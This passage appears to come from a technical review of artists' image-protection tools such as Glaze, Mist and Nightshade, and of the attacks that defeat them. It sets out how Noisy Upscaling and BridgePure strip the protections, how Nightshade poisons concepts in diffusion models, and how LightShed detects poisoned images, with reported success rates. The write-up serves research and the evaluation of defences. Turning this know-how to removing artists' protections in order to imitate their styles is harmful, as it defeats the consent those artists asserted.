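$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{10 \cdot 5} \sum_{\text{prompts}}^{10} \; \sum_{\text{annotators}}^{5} \mathbf{1}[\text{mimicry from protected art preferred}]$$

The term in brackets is 1 if the annotator prefers the picture from the model trained on protected art and 0 otherwise, so each rate is the share of 50 votes on one question that favor that picture. At 50%, people can't tell which model was trained on protected art. A rate near zero means the protection nearly always makes the imitation visibly worse.

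### What Glaze's own figures imply

Glaze's makers asked artists to rate imitations one set at a time, not to choose between two. The artists' ratings still limit how high a success rate such a choice should produce.

Suppose somebody thinks that the imitation from unprotected art works and the imitation from protected art doesn't. That person will choose the first. Anyone who chooses the second must therefore think either that the unprotected imitation failed or that the protected one succeeded. By the Glaze figures, the unprotected imitation failed in about 4% of cases and the protected one succeeded in about 6%. Even if those cases never overlap, they add up to

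$$P(\text{protected preferred}) \;\le\; 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10.$$

So the success rate should have been 10% at most. Hönig and colleagues used their public script and did not try to get around Glaze, yet the protected imitation won 30.8% of the votes on style and 22.2% on quality.

They attribute the gap mainly to the change of script, but some of it may come from the judges and the choice of artists. In a separate check, their annotators rated imitations from unprotected art as successful in a little over 70% of cases, compared with about 96% in the Glaze survey. If nearly 30% of unprotected imitations fail, the same calculation gives a limit of about 36% instead of 10%. If people choose at random between two failures, even a perfect protection could score up to 15%.

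Comparing the tools within the new study avoids this difficulty. When the attacker used no countermeasures, the success rate, averaged over the votes on quality and style, was 14.2% for Mist, 16.7% for Anti-DreamBooth and 26.5% for Glaze. Glaze gave less protection than the other two against somebody who simply trained on the pictures, but the drop from its makers' results may be smaller than the figures of 10% and 30% suggest.

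### Results of the attacks

The attacks narrowed the differences between the tools. The table averages the rates for quality and style over all ten artists.

| Treatment of the protected pictures | Anti-DreamBooth | Glaze | Mist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 26.5% | 14.2% |
| Added noise | 25.9% | 32.5% | 28.2% |
| DiffPure | 28.8% | 34.8% | 36.6% |
| IMPRESS++ | 30.4% | 31.6% | 34.5% |
| Noisy Upscaling | 44.5% | 40.5% | 43.5% |
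| Best of the four for each prompt | 54.5% | 53.9% | 57.7% |

Noisy Upscaling was the strongest single attack on every tool, and its success rate for the median artist was above 40% against all three. The extra complexity of IMPRESS++ did little to help the attacker. A success rate of 50% would mean the protections had no effect. At 40 to 45%, 11 or 12 of every 20 votes went to the imitation from unprotected art, so the protections still had a small effect, but one unlikely to deter a copyist who just wants usable pictures.

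Noisy Upscaling had a success rate of 43.5% for contemporary artists, the people the tools are for, and 42.2% for historical artists. These results don't support the Glaze team's argument that cleaning works poorly for artists whose styles the model doesn't already know.

A copyist can also try all four attacks and keep the best picture. To simulate this, Hönig and colleagues used the attack that annotators' votes showed to be most successful for each prompt. The resulting score was above 50% for every tool, though choosing the best attack after the vote raises the score on its own.

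The averages don't show how much results varied between artists. On quality, Noisy Upscaling against Mist scored 66% for one contemporary artist and 12% for another. The second artist was the best protected overall, and the team suggests this is related to the model's poor imitation of that artist even from unprotected art. When all five annotators preferred the unprotected imitation, they often found that neither picture matched the real style well. Poor imitation can't be the whole explanation, since two equally bad imitations should split the votes evenly. The tools give artists no way to find out in advance whether their style is well protected.

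### How far the results reach

Ten artists are too few to say which kinds of art are easiest to protect. Each artist's rate on a question is based on 50 votes, so a difference of ten percentage points between two artists could easily be due to chance. The averages for each tool are more reliable because they combine ten times as many votes.

The judges were not artists. Hönig and colleagues approached artists, but most did not want to take part in a study that might show the weaknesses of tools they depended on. A few did confirm that the attacks worked on their own styles. Lay judges may miss flaws that a professional would see, which would make the attacks seem more effective than they are. But most customers are lay people too. Several artists surveyed by Shan and colleagues said they could spot differences between AI imitations and originals on close inspection, but doubted that the public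 would.

All the results come from a single base model, Stable Diffusion 2.1. It was the best open model when the protections came out, and all three teams had said their tools worked against it, so it was a fair choice for judging their claims. The results don't show how well the tools would work against newer models with different encoders.

Hönig and colleagues also tested Mist under less favorable conditions than its makers did. They set its budget at 8/255, less than half of what Liang and Wu had used. They tested only the encoder mode, not the default, because they could not get strong protection from the denoiser term. A larger budget might have raised Mist's score, but it would have changed the art more visibly. This objection doesn't apply to Glaze, which they tested at the strongest setting in the public program.

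### The Glaze team's reply

Glaze's makers responded in a technical note on their website, confirming that Noisy Upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0. Their main objection is that the more of the perturbation the attack removes, the more it destroys of the artist's own detail, which the copyist wants to learn. They compare the attack to firing many small pellets at a picture and letting a diffusion model fill in the holes.

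According to the note, the treatment damages some styles more than others. Art with flat colours and little texture survives it well, so it's easier to attack. The treatment removes the character of textured work along with the perturbation, and faces and high-contrast art also cause problems for the attacker. Styles that the base model has already learned, such as anime, are especially vulnerable.

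Hönig and colleagues measured this kind of damage by applying Noisy Upscaling to unprotected originals by six of the artists and asking annotators to compare the results with the untouched versions. The annotators preferred the quality of the treated picture exactly half the time, and its style 48.3% of the time. So the attack doesn't do much visible harm on average. But the test covered only two works by each artist, and an average could hide serious damage to one textured painting.

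The results for individual artists give the Glaze team some support. In the votes on quality, Noisy Upscaling against Glaze scored 56% for both Mucha and Hopper, who are known for broad areas of fairly even colour, but only 26% for Dürer, known for dense fine lines. The votes on style fit less well, since Hopper and Dürer both scored 38%. An artist's style probably does have an effect, but ten artists are too few to establish how large it is.

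The makers also had to revise their first tests, which used their own version of the attack. After the researchers shared the original code, the makers added new examples and acknowledged that this code "does produce better quality images", so at least some of the damage in the first examples came from the makers' version. The makers still maintain that results vary a good deal between artists, and argue that a protection can be worth having even if somebody eventually breaks it.

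### Newer versions and later tests

The Glaze and Mist teams both released new versions after the user study had ended. Hönig and colleagues tried Noisy Upscaling against Glaze 2.0 on the work of one contemporary cartoon-style artist and got nearly perfect imitations. They chose cartoons because the Glaze team had promised better protection for smooth art in its release notes. But the Glaze team also says such art is among the easiest to attack, so the result may not hold for a textured oil painting. The second version of Mist did no better with the same artist. Both new versions changed the pictures more visibly. The tests of the new versions were spot checks of example images, without annotators.

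Glaze's makers responded to Noisy Upscaling with version 2.1. They described it as a set of short-term changes that make the tool more resistant to the attack, and said a stronger update would follow. As evidence of the added resistance, they published examples of detailed photographs, highly textured art and art with smooth gradients. They gave no success rates, so we can't tell from the examples how often version 2.1 works or how it compares with the versions in the user study. They now list Noisy Upscaling on the Glaze website as one of two known attacks, but on the same page they still tell artists that adding noise doesn't break the protection.

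Other researchers have since included the upscaling attack in their own tests. *StyleGuard* (2025) uses one upscaler to compute its perturbation and another with a different architecture to test whether the protection carries over. This is a better check than reusing the same upscaler, but both upscalers belong to the Stable Diffusion family, and an attacker can use something else.

*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need…* (2026) compares Noisy Upscaling with general-purpose image models as attacks on Mist-protected pictures. Wang and colleagues tested both Glaze 2.1 and Mist. They imitated styles with the same procedure as Hönig's team, but their attacker also had a few unprotected originals and could run the protection tool on them.

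## What can an attacker do with a few unprotected originals?

An attacker who saved a few of an artist's pictures before the artist started using Glaze can run Glaze on them and compare the results with the originals. Wang and colleagues call this *protection leakage*. Their attack, BridgePure, uses such before-and-after pairs to learn how to reverse a tool's changes. It can then clean protected pictures whose originals the attacker has never seen.

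Their definition gives the attacker three things:

- a large set $\mathcal{D}'$ of protected images;
- a much smaller set $\mathcal{D}_a$ of unprotected images of the same kind, such as other works by the same artist, none of which is the original of an image in $\mathcal{D}'$;
- the protection tool $\mathcal{P}$ as a "black box", which the attacker can run on any image without knowing how it works.

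Running the tool on the small set produces matched pairs:

$$\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_a = \{(x,\, \mathcal{P}(x)) : x \in \mathcal{D}_a\}$$

These pairs are the leakage. Wang and colleagues wanted to know how far they help an attacker to clean the large set.

The originals might be older uploads, photographs that other people took at a party, or visitors' photographs of paintings in a gallery. A gallery photograph may be less representative of the artist's files because its lighting and angle differ. It still makes a valid pair, since the attacker creates the protected copy by running the tool on the photograph itself. Artists who were posting before Glaze came out in 2023 probably have unprotected work in circulation that they can't withdraw.

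Radiya-Dixit's group had earlier trained a face recogniser on pairs, and Glaze's makers had little success retraining an encoder on them. Both attacks trained a model to tolerate the perturbation. BridgePure instead removes the perturbation from the image, so the attacker can then train any model as usual. LightShed, a system for detecting protected images, also learns from pairs.

### A hidden method that anyone can use

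Kerckhoffs' principle is that a system's security must not depend on keeping its method secret. Auguste Kerckhoffs published it in 1883 as one of six design rules for military ciphers. As the textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* describes it, the enemy knows the system and has access to it.

Being able to run a protection tool may help an attacker more than knowing how it works. Capturing a good cipher machine lets an enemy encrypt any number of messages, but it doesn't help them read messages encrypted under someone else's key. Glaze and Mist have no such key, so what they do to one picture is a fairly good guide to what they do to another. Glaze does choose its target style partly at random, but its makers didn't design that choice as a secret. Even if the code is closed, an attacker can run the tool and see its effects.

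### Pairs, clean images and leaked code

An attacker can also mix unprotected images into the training set with the protected ones, which requires no pairs, tools or cleaning. In *Location Matters*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects SEAL, their protection for photographs of faces, which changes only 5% of an image's pixels. They fine-tuned a model with DreamBooth on four photographs of each person and counted how often a detector found no face in the generated pictures.

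| Share of the photographs protected | Generated pictures with no detectable face |
|---|---|
| 100% | 93% |
| 75% | 88% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 25% | 33% |

The figure was about zero without protection. SEAL seems to hold up better than Anti-DreamBooth when clean photographs are mixed with protected ones, although the two teams used different test conditions. Anti-DreamBooth lost more than half of its effect when half the photographs were clean.

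The figures come from ten people and a single prompt. In another of the paper's tests, what appears to be the same set-up with full protection scored 97%, so the drop from 93% to 88% could be chance. The measure also doesn't capture whether the faces that do appear look like the right person. With half the photographs protected, nearly a third of the pictures contain a face, and somebody who needs one convincing fake can keep generating. SEAL is more vulnerable to mild JPEG compression than to mixing. Yang and colleagues found that after compression only 3% of the generated pictures lacked a face, and likeness to the real person returned almost to its unprotected level.

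Wang and colleagues compared mixing with pairs. They tested nine protections for classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories. The attacker had 40,000 protected images and either 500 or 4,000 unprotected ones. One attacker added the unprotected images to the training set. The other used them to make pairs, trained BridgePure on the pairs, and used it to clean the protected images. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on normal pictures, averaged over the nine protections.

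| Attacker's use of the unprotected images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixes in 500 | 49.3% | 24.0% |
| Mixes in 4,000 | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| Makes 500 pairs | 91.9% | 70.3% |
| Makes 4,000 pairs | 93.7% | 73.4% |
| *No protection at all* | *94.0%* | *74.3%* |

On both collections, the 500 pairs weakened all nine protections more than 4,000 clean images mixed into the training set did. A clean image adds only its own content, while a pair also carries information about the perturbation, which the attacker can use on all 40,000 protected images.

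An attacker may have pairs for only part of what the owner has protected. Wang and colleagues call this *partial protection leakage* and tested it on CIFAR-100 with LSP, the artificial shortcut perturbations from Yu's group. The attacker had pairs from 10 or 20 of the 100 categories. Five pairs per category were enough to make accuracy on those categories higher than a classifier trained on clean data achieved.

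That doesn't mean the cleaning improved on the originals, because the other categories were still protected and the classifier had probably learned to recognise them by their perturbations. A normal test picture has no perturbation, so the classifier would be more likely to choose one of the cleaned categories, which was the right answer in this test. The result still matters to an individual owner, because an attacker who wants one person's pictures needs pairs only for pictures like those.

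If the protection algorithm's code leaks, an attacker can design an attack around its exact calculation, as Carlini and Wagner did with the blur. The attacker can also make pairs of original and protected images even if the makers withdraw the program. BridgePure works without the code, as long as the attacker can run the tool.

### Learning to run the tool backwards

An ordinary diffusion model learns a route from random noise to a picture. BridgePure uses a diffusion bridge, which learns a route between two pictures, in this case the original $x$ and its protected version $x'$. Zhou, Lou and colleagues (2023) developed the method in *Denoising Diffusion Bridge Models* to translate one kind of image into another.

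The first step is to define a random path that starts at the original and is certain to end at the protected image. In the version that BridgePure uses by default, the picture at time $t$ on the path is

$$x_t = (1-w_t)\,x + w_t\,x' + \sigma_t\sqrt{1-w_t}\;n, \qquad w_t = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_T^2}$$

where $n$ is random noise and $\sigma_t$ rises from zero at the start to $\sigma_T$ at the end. In words, each point on the path is a blend of the two pictures plus some noise. The weight $w_t$ goes from 0 to 1, so the blend changes gradually from the original to the protected version. The noise vanishes at both ends and is strongest where the two pictures have equal weight.

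Next comes the training. The program picks a pair and a random point on its path, and shows a neural network the noisy blend, the protected picture and the time. The network has to guess the original:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda(t)\,\| D_\theta(x_t, x', t) - x \|^2\right]$$

$D_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the original, and $\lambda(t)$ sets how much errors count at different points on the path. Zhou and colleagues state the objective in terms of the *score*, the direction in which a noisy picture becomes more probable. On this path, the score and the best estimate of the original can each be computed from the other. Training requires the true original for every protected picture, which makes matched pairs valuable to an attacker. Unmatched sets of clean and protected images would not be enough, as *Structured Diffusion Bridges* (2026) also notes about this type of model.

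The attacker can then run the path in reverse on a protected picture whose original is missing. The network estimates the original, and the program moves the picture a little way towards that estimate and may add a little fresh noise. This repeats from each new position until the picture reaches the unprotected end of the path.

BridgePure's network receives the protected picture at every step, so it can copy the brushwork, which is nearly all still there, and has to learn only what to remove. DiffPure works only from a noisy version of the picture and has to generate whatever detail the noise has hidden.

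Wang and colleagues checked this with two standard measures of image similarity. On CIFAR-10, BridgePure brought the protected pictures closer to their originals. The other purifiers removed the protective effect to varying degrees but left the pictures less like the originals than before. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports a similar result for adversarial examples, where purifiers rarely restored the model's original response and mostly smoothed the perturbation into a more uniform one.

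The attack takes little computing power. For the CIFAR tests, training an untrained network took about a day on one data-centre graphics card, and cleaning larger photographs then took about two seconds each. With very few pairs, the network may memorise them without learning anything that applies to other pictures. Adding slight noise to the protected pictures can counter this, but it made the attack work better against some protections and worse against others.

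### How much a few hundred pairs restore

In the main CIFAR-10 test, the researchers trained a classifier on the cleaned pictures and tested it on normal ones. EM is the error-minimising noise that Huang and colleagues introduced. REM is a later version designed to survive adversarial training, in which a model learns from deliberately altered images. OPS, the One-Pixel Shortcut, changes a single pixel, and TAP uses adversarial examples as the protected images. The "best older method" is the most accurate of four earlier attacks. Three of them clean the images, and the fourth is adversarial training.

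| Protection | No attack | Best older method | BridgePure, 500 pairs | BridgePure, 4,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 23.8% | 90.7% | 93.6% | 93.9% |
| LSP | 13.9% | 91.2% | 93.8% | 93.9% |
| OPS | 13.7% | 89.5% | 93.3% | 93.5% |
| REM | 21.0% | 90.4% | 84.3% | 93.5% |
| TAP | 9.5% | 91.6% | 86.8% | 92.9% |

A classifier trained on clean data reached 94.0%, so BridgePure undid EM, LSP and OPS almost completely with 500 pairs. It needed more pairs to outperform the older methods against REM and TAP. But those methods relied on far more unprotected images. The most accurate of them adapted its model with 10,000, and another used a model trained on 50,000.

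Much smaller leaks were enough against LSP. On CIFAR-10, 100 pairs restored accuracy to 93%. On CIFAR-100, 100 pairs restored it to only 50% and 200 pairs to 69%, compared with 74% for clean data. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of categories, since 100 pairs include about ten examples per category in CIFAR-10 but only one in CIFAR-100. They ran this series of tests, with leaks as small as 20 pairs, only on LSP. Its patterns are rather regular, so an attacker might need many more pairs to defeat a harder protection. A fair test should report accuracy for different numbers of leaked pairs, which is more informative than a single score.

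The results were similar for larger pictures. One test used 25,000 protected photographs of 100 people and a classifier that had to identify the person. Protection cut its accuracy from 87.8% to between 1.7% and 3.2%. With 500 pairs, accuracy returned to 87.8% for EM and LSP and rose to 82.5% for TAP. With 4,000 pairs, it reached 87.5% for TAP. DiffPure restored accuracy to 86.5% for EM but only 78.0% for LSP and 79.6% for TAP. The 500 pairs average about five per person, roughly as many old photographs as a friend might have. But the attacker's pairs were spread across the whole group, and the number for any one person could vary.

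### How realistic the leaks were

In the main tests, Wang and colleagues protected the target images and the leaked images together in one run, then gave the attacker the leaked originals paired with their protected versions. A real attacker would run the tool separately. Methods such as EM and REM fit the perturbations to the collection they are protecting, so a separate run could produce different patterns, and pairs from that run might be less useful against the target images. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up may leak slightly more information than their definition allows.

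They therefore repeated the test with EM, OPS and TAP, fitting each protection only to the 40,000 target images and then applying it to the attacker's images. For EM, they used a variant with one pattern per category. On CIFAR-10, 500 pairs restored accuracy to 94.0% for this variant and 93.0% for OPS, as before. For TAP, 500 pairs restored accuracy to only 80.2%, compared with 86.8% in the joint test, though 4,000 pairs again restored it to about 93%.

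This answers only part of the objection. The perturbations on the attacker's images were still fitted to the victim's collection, which a stranger wouldn't have. One pattern per category is also much easier to learn than a different pattern for every image, and REM was not among the three. For REM and per-image EM, the main figures are best read as what an unusually well-placed attacker could achieve. The objection doesn't apply to LSP, whose patterns don't have to be fitted to a collection, or to Glaze and Mist, which process whatever picture the user supplies.

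The main CIFAR scores are also the best of four combinations of settings, and the scores for larger pictures are the best of two. Wang and colleagues present them as the worst case for the owner. Choosing the best score after the test favours the attack, but it can hardly explain a rise from 24% to 94%. This choice matters more where the attack and older methods have similar scores.

Against classifier protections, an attacker did much worse when the pairs came from a different dataset or a different protection, so the attacker generally needs similar images and has to know which tool the owner used. When the researchers trained BridgePure on 4,000 pairs from CIFAR-100 and used it to clean CIFAR-10, accuracy exceeded 90% for OPS and LSP, but it was 64% for EM and 30% for REM. When they trained it on CIFAR-10 and cleaned CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed below 60% for all nine protections. Pairs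 made with one protection usually helped little against another.

### The test on paintings

The evidence for generated art is much thinner. Wang and colleagues used paintings by one artist, Stanislav Voloshin, with his permission. They protected 20 paintings with Glaze 2.1 and with Mist, and gave the attacker 5 or 10 of his other paintings to make pairs. They then cleaned the 20 protected paintings, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them and generated pictures from the ten prompts Hönig and colleagues used.

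Without cleaning, the model trained on Glaze-protected paintings filled its pictures with irregular patterns, and the one trained on Mist-protected paintings produced block-like marks. These flaws disappeared when the paintings were first cleaned with BridgePure, even when it was trained on only 5 pairs of images. The researchers judged this by eye and published examples, but they collected no ratings and calculated no success rate, so these results don't show whether BridgePure works better than Noisy Upscaling.

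There are only five pairs instead of 500, but one of Voloshin's paintings at full size has about four times as many pixels as 500 CIFAR pictures together. The researchers cut the pairs into 1,000 smaller ones. If a tool changes brushwork in much the same way across a canvas, a single large painting contains many examples of that change.

The researchers also compared the cleaned paintings. Noisy Upscaling and another purifier left visible patterns. A third, called PDM, removed the patterns about as well as BridgePure but smoothed out sharp brushstrokes that BridgePure kept. An attack trained on examples of the tool's changes may therefore avoid the Glaze team's objection to Noisy Upscaling, which is that it destroys the artist's own detail. But the comparison shows only a few paintings by one artist, chosen by the people who designed BridgePure.

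A simpler attack would be to fine-tune a model on the 10 unprotected paintings alone. Wang and colleagues do not report how good those imitations would be, so we can't tell how much the cleaned paintings added. There were also a quarter or half as many leaked paintings as protected ones, whereas the leaked images in the CIFAR tests were a small fraction of the protected ones, as the definition requires.

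A further experiment avoids this problem and may be more worrying for artists. The researchers trained BridgePure on 10 pairs made from paintings by Claude Monet and used it on Voloshin's protected work. The generated pictures again showed no trace of the protection, with either tool. Glaze chooses target styles at random and probably chose different ones for the two painters, but this doesn't seem to have hindered the attack. BridgePure trained on Mist pairs also cleaned Glaze-protected paintings effectively, and training on Glaze pairs largely reduced the patterns from Mist. If these results hold for other artists, a copyist could use old paintings in the public domain and would need no originals by the victim. But like the main art test, these results come from one target artist and include no ratings.

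### Remedies and their costs

Since nobody can stop every unprotected image from leaking, Wang and colleagues focus on keeping attackers from running the tool on the images they find. In the NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper, they say they have warned several providers. They also say nobody has yet thoroughly evaluated their proposed remedies.

The most detailed proposal would require users to prove they hold the copyright in a work before the service protects it. The provider would also keep a register of styles. No two users could register the same style, no user could register conflicting styles, and each user could protect only work that matched their registered style. A copyist who uploaded someone else's paintings would then get no protected versions back.

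Such a service would need staff to examine claims and settle disputes, which is expensive for a free tool. It would also have to decide where one style ends and another begins. Many illustrators work in closely related styles, and the rules would shut out whoever registered second. An artist who paints in oils and also draws cartoons might fail the consistency test. People who publish under a pseudonym would have to identify themselves to the provider.

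Even then, the check might not work for art. The Monet experiment suggests that an attacker could register as an ordinary artist, protect their own paintings, and learn enough from the pairs of original and protected images to clean other people's. The transfer from Mist to Glaze suggests another way around the check, because an attacker could make pairs with Mist even if Glaze verified every user. Both results come from small tests, but they are the best available evidence on whether the proposal would help.

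Ownership checks would also require providers to give up programs that run on the user's computer, because nobody can control who uses those. Artists would have to upload their unprotected originals to a server, and a break-in there could expose thousands of portfolios at once. The provider would also have to pay for computation that users' machines now do. The change would not help existing pictures, since anyone who kept an old copy of the program could keep making pairs with it.

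Giving each user a secret setting would be closer to Kerckhoffs's principle. Wang and colleagues recommend that open-source tools include special parameters or random seeds, so that an attacker who has the code can't reproduce an owner's perturbations exactly. But the attacker may not need to reproduce them exactly. The secret would have to change the perturbation so much that pairs made with one setting were useless against another, and every setting would still have to fool the same encoder.

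Random variation alone gave little protection in the closest test. The researchers simulated a service that applied one of five classifier protections, chosen at random, to each image. With 250 pairs from the same service, BridgePure restored CIFAR-10 accuracy to 93.0%. Mixing the protections had also weakened them before any attack, since a classifier trained on the protected images reached 61.6%. Using the same secret for all of one owner's images might avoid that weakness, but the experiment didn't test this.

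Designers could instead try to make the perturbation itself harder to remove. *Latent Diffusion Unlearning* (2025) reports that its protection resists DiffPure, and *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) introduces AntiPure, built to withstand cleaning by diffusion models. AntiPure assumes that the owner has full access to the model the attacker will use. Resistance to DiffPure is also weak evidence of resistance to BridgePure, which learns from the protection's own output, because a new kind of perturbation would give the attacker new pairs of original and protected images to train on.

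Artists could publish decoys, images crafted to mislead an attacker who collects them for training. But decoys would fill a portfolio with images that weren't made for viewers, and they wouldn't affect an attacker who trained on Monet's paintings instead. Wang and colleagues give simpler advice, which is to expose as few unprotected images as possible. Following it also means being careful about replacing old uploads with protected copies, because anyone who saved the old version would then have a matched pair without running the protection tool.

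## Can poisoned images be detected and filtered out?

The University of Chicago group behind Glaze also built Nightshade, which aims to corrupt what a large model learns about a whole concept, such as "dog", rather than hide one artist's style. A company that ignores artists' opt-outs should end up with a worse model. Ben Zhao, one of Nightshade's makers, said on the University of Chicago's Big Brains podcast that it should give "a little bit of teeth to copyright". In a statement quoted by DailyAI, the team says it wants to make unlicensed data so costly that paying artists for a licence becomes a realistic alternative, and that it isn't trying to break models.

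### A dog that encodes as a cat

Researchers call this kind of protection data poisoning. It used to look hopeless against image generators, which train on billions of pictures, because earlier methods had to poison close to 20% of the training set. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nightshade* that usually only thousands of those pictures are associated with any one concept, so someone who wants to corrupt "dog" has to outweigh only the other pictures of dogs.

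A crude way to do it is to publish pictures of cats with captions that call them dogs. Anyone who compares the picture with the caption will notice. Nightshade hides the mismatch in the perturbation:

1. It starts from ordinary pictures of dogs whose captions clearly mention a dog.
2. An existing image generator makes a picture of something unrelated, such as a cat. This picture is the anchor, $x_a$.
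3. Nightshade perturbs the dog picture $x$ until its code is close to the anchor's, while keeping the visible change below a limit $p$:

$$\min_\delta \; \|F(x+\delta) - F(x_a)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{LPIPS}(x+\delta,\, x) \le p$$

Here $F$ is a feature extractor, such as the encoder of a latent diffusion model. People still see a dog, and the caption still fits. But the denoiser trains on the encoder's output, so it gets a code close to that of a cat, paired with the word "dog".

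Nightshade's calculation is much like Glaze's, but its target image shows a different subject rather than the same scene in another style. These target images, called anchors, come from a generator because generated pictures of cats, for example, resemble each other more than photographs of cats do. The poisoned images then all pull the model in roughly the same direction, so it takes fewer of them to change what the model associates with the concept.

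Shan and colleagues tested this on four models of the time. They trained one latent diffusion model from scratch on about a million captioned pictures, and further trained three existing models (Stable Diffusion 2, its successor SDXL and DeepFloyd) on about 100,000. With 50 poisoned images, a prompt for the poisoned concept produced the wrong thing 70 to 80% of the time, and with 200 images, over 84% of the time. The damage also spread to related words, such as from "dog" to "puppy" and "wolf". Poisoning enough separate concepts made a model fail on prompts of every kind.

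These figures date from 2023 and come from much smaller training runs than a company would use to build a model. Fifty poisoned images are a far larger share of 100,000 images than of 5 billion, and the smaller set also has far fewer clean images of dogs to outweigh. The results show that a few dozen poisoned images can ruin a concept when someone updates an existing model on a modest new collection. They are weaker evidence about a model trained from scratch on everything a company can download.

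### Learning to draw only the poison

If so few images are enough, a filter has to catch nearly all of them. Shan's group tried several general checks on training data, such as discarding images with unusually high training loss or captions that matched poorly, but none reliably stopped the poisoning. However, general checks rely on guesses about what poisoned images look like, whereas anyone who can run Nightshade can make some and study them.

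*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025), presented at the USENIX Security conference, works this way. Like BridgePure, it learns from matched pairs that the attacker makes with the public tools, but it adds a detector.

Subtracting the original from the protected version in each pair gives the exact perturbation, $\delta = x' - x$.

LightShed next trains an autoencoder, an encoder and decoder that usually learn together to reproduce a whole picture. This one instead learns to output only an estimate of the perturbation, $\hat\delta$. A clean picture has no perturbation, so the output should be nearly blank.

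Detection then comes down to asking how blank the output is. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, describe the test as a threshold on Shannon entropy:

$$H(\hat\delta) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the output's pixels that have the value $i$. An output with the same value everywhere has an entropy of zero, and a varied pattern has a higher one. By default LightShed flags a picture when the entropy is above about 0.07.

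If it flags the picture, it subtracts the estimate:

$$\hat{x} = x' - \hat\delta = x + (\delta - \hat\delta)$$

Only the part of the perturbation that the network got wrong remains, so the estimate doesn't have to be perfect as long as this remainder is too weak to move the code far.

Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed caught 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged none of the clean ones. They also report that it removed the perturbations effectively, and that what it learns carries over between protection techniques, so one trained model can recognise poison from different tools. How well it carries over seems to depend on the tool. In a later independent test, *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need…* found that LightShed did clearly worse on Mist than general-purpose image models.

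*LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025), from TU Darmstadt, one of the researchers' own institutions, says Glaze and Nightshade offer "only a false sense of protection". The team told the University of Cambridge that it published the attack to prompt better tools, and the LightShed project page offers the code only to researchers who ask for it. Restricting the code slows down casual users, but a company with its own engineers could build something similar from the published method.

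### Why the perturbations are so easy to find

In December 2025, Martin and colleagues tried to explain LightShed's success by studying both the perturbations and the network. They protected nine pictures with Glaze, with Nightshade, and with Nightshade followed by Glaze, and recorded how LightShed's internal layers responded. The response to protected pictures was strongest in the second and third layers, which process fairly fine visual detail, and faded in the deeper ones.

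Martin and colleagues also analysed the perturbations without LightShed, using a Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves with different spacings and directions. Glaze and Nightshade mostly changed the picture along directions already prominent in it, such as those of its main edges and shading, whereas random noise would add energy in all directions. The researchers conclude that the perturbations have a regular structure tied to the picture's content. This makes them hard for people to see but also compressible, so an autoencoder can learn to reproduce them.

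Another of Martin and colleagues' tests supports this less well than they suggest. They blacked out one patch of the clean picture at a time and measured how far the result differed from the protected version. Inside a blacked-out patch, that difference is the brightness of the protected picture, which is much larger than any perturbation. The maps therefore mainly show where the picture is bright. Martin and colleagues noticed that the maps for all the tools looked almost identical on a smoothly shaded cube.

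Their most informative experiment tested what LightShed flags. They laid six kinds of noise over one clean picture, using masks of different shapes and strengths, and ran all 288 resulting images through the unmodified detector.

| Noise laid over the clean picture | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| From Nightshade followed by Glaze | 100% |
| From Nightshade | 93.8% |
| Random, pixel by pixel | 77.1% |
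| From Glaze | 50.0% |
| Random, enlarged twofold | 41.7% |
| Random, enlarged fourfold | 0% |

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Training-Time Image Protection in Diffusion Models*, the 2026 workshop version of the work by Martin, Chan and Ma, makes it clearer that the rates come from these artificial overlays and not from whole protected artworks. They therefore don't show that half of all Glazed pictures escape detection. The noise is harder to find when the mask lets only a little of it through. LightShed flagged 30.6% of the pictures with the faintest masks, compared with 72.2% at medium strength. In both versions, the text puts Glaze noise among the most detectable kinds but the table contradicts this, so the result for Glaze is best treated as unsettled.

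LightShed flagged the random noise more often than the noise from Glaze, even though the random noise has no connection to the picture's content. LightShed therefore can't rely only on that connection to detect perturbations. Enlarging the random noise, which turns fine speckle into soft blotches, made it progressively harder to detect. LightShed may respond mainly to fine-grained perturbations like those in its training data, and miss coarser patterns because it never learned to detect them.

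The perfect score on clean pictures may also not extend to those with random grain, such as photographs taken in poor light and scans of old prints. A detector that flags speckle might flag some of these too, depending on how strong the grain is and what the clean pictures in LightShed's training data looked like.

Judging from the table, using both tools on a picture probably makes it easier to detect. Making the noise less regular may not do much to prevent detection. In the workshop version, Martin and colleagues built more variable noise, fine in busy areas and coarse in flat ones, and LightShed still detected it at a rate between those for Glaze and Nightshade. That noise did not have to protect the picture, but a real protection must also move the code towards a target, which leaves its designer less freedom to hide it. An attacker could also retrain the detector, which was frozen in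 all these tests.

### When the trainer throws the picture away

Before LightShed existed, Nightshade argued that detection would still give owners what they want, because a company that discards a poisoned picture doesn't train on it. A good detector would then act as a "do-not-train" filter. On this view, the perturbation is an opt-out that companies have a selfish reason to respect. Unlike a notice on the artist's website, it stays in the file when somebody reposts the picture elsewhere.

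The argument works for a company that doesn't care about any particular picture. A company with 5 billion images can lose a few million without noticing, so even frequent false alarms would do little harm. Missed poison would also be tolerable at the accuracy Foerster's team reports. If a collection contained a million Nightshade images, a detector that catches 99.98% would let through about 200, spread over many concepts and among far more clean pictures than in the 2023 experiments. A detector that caught 90% would let through 100,000, so the company has good reason to discard anything doubtful.

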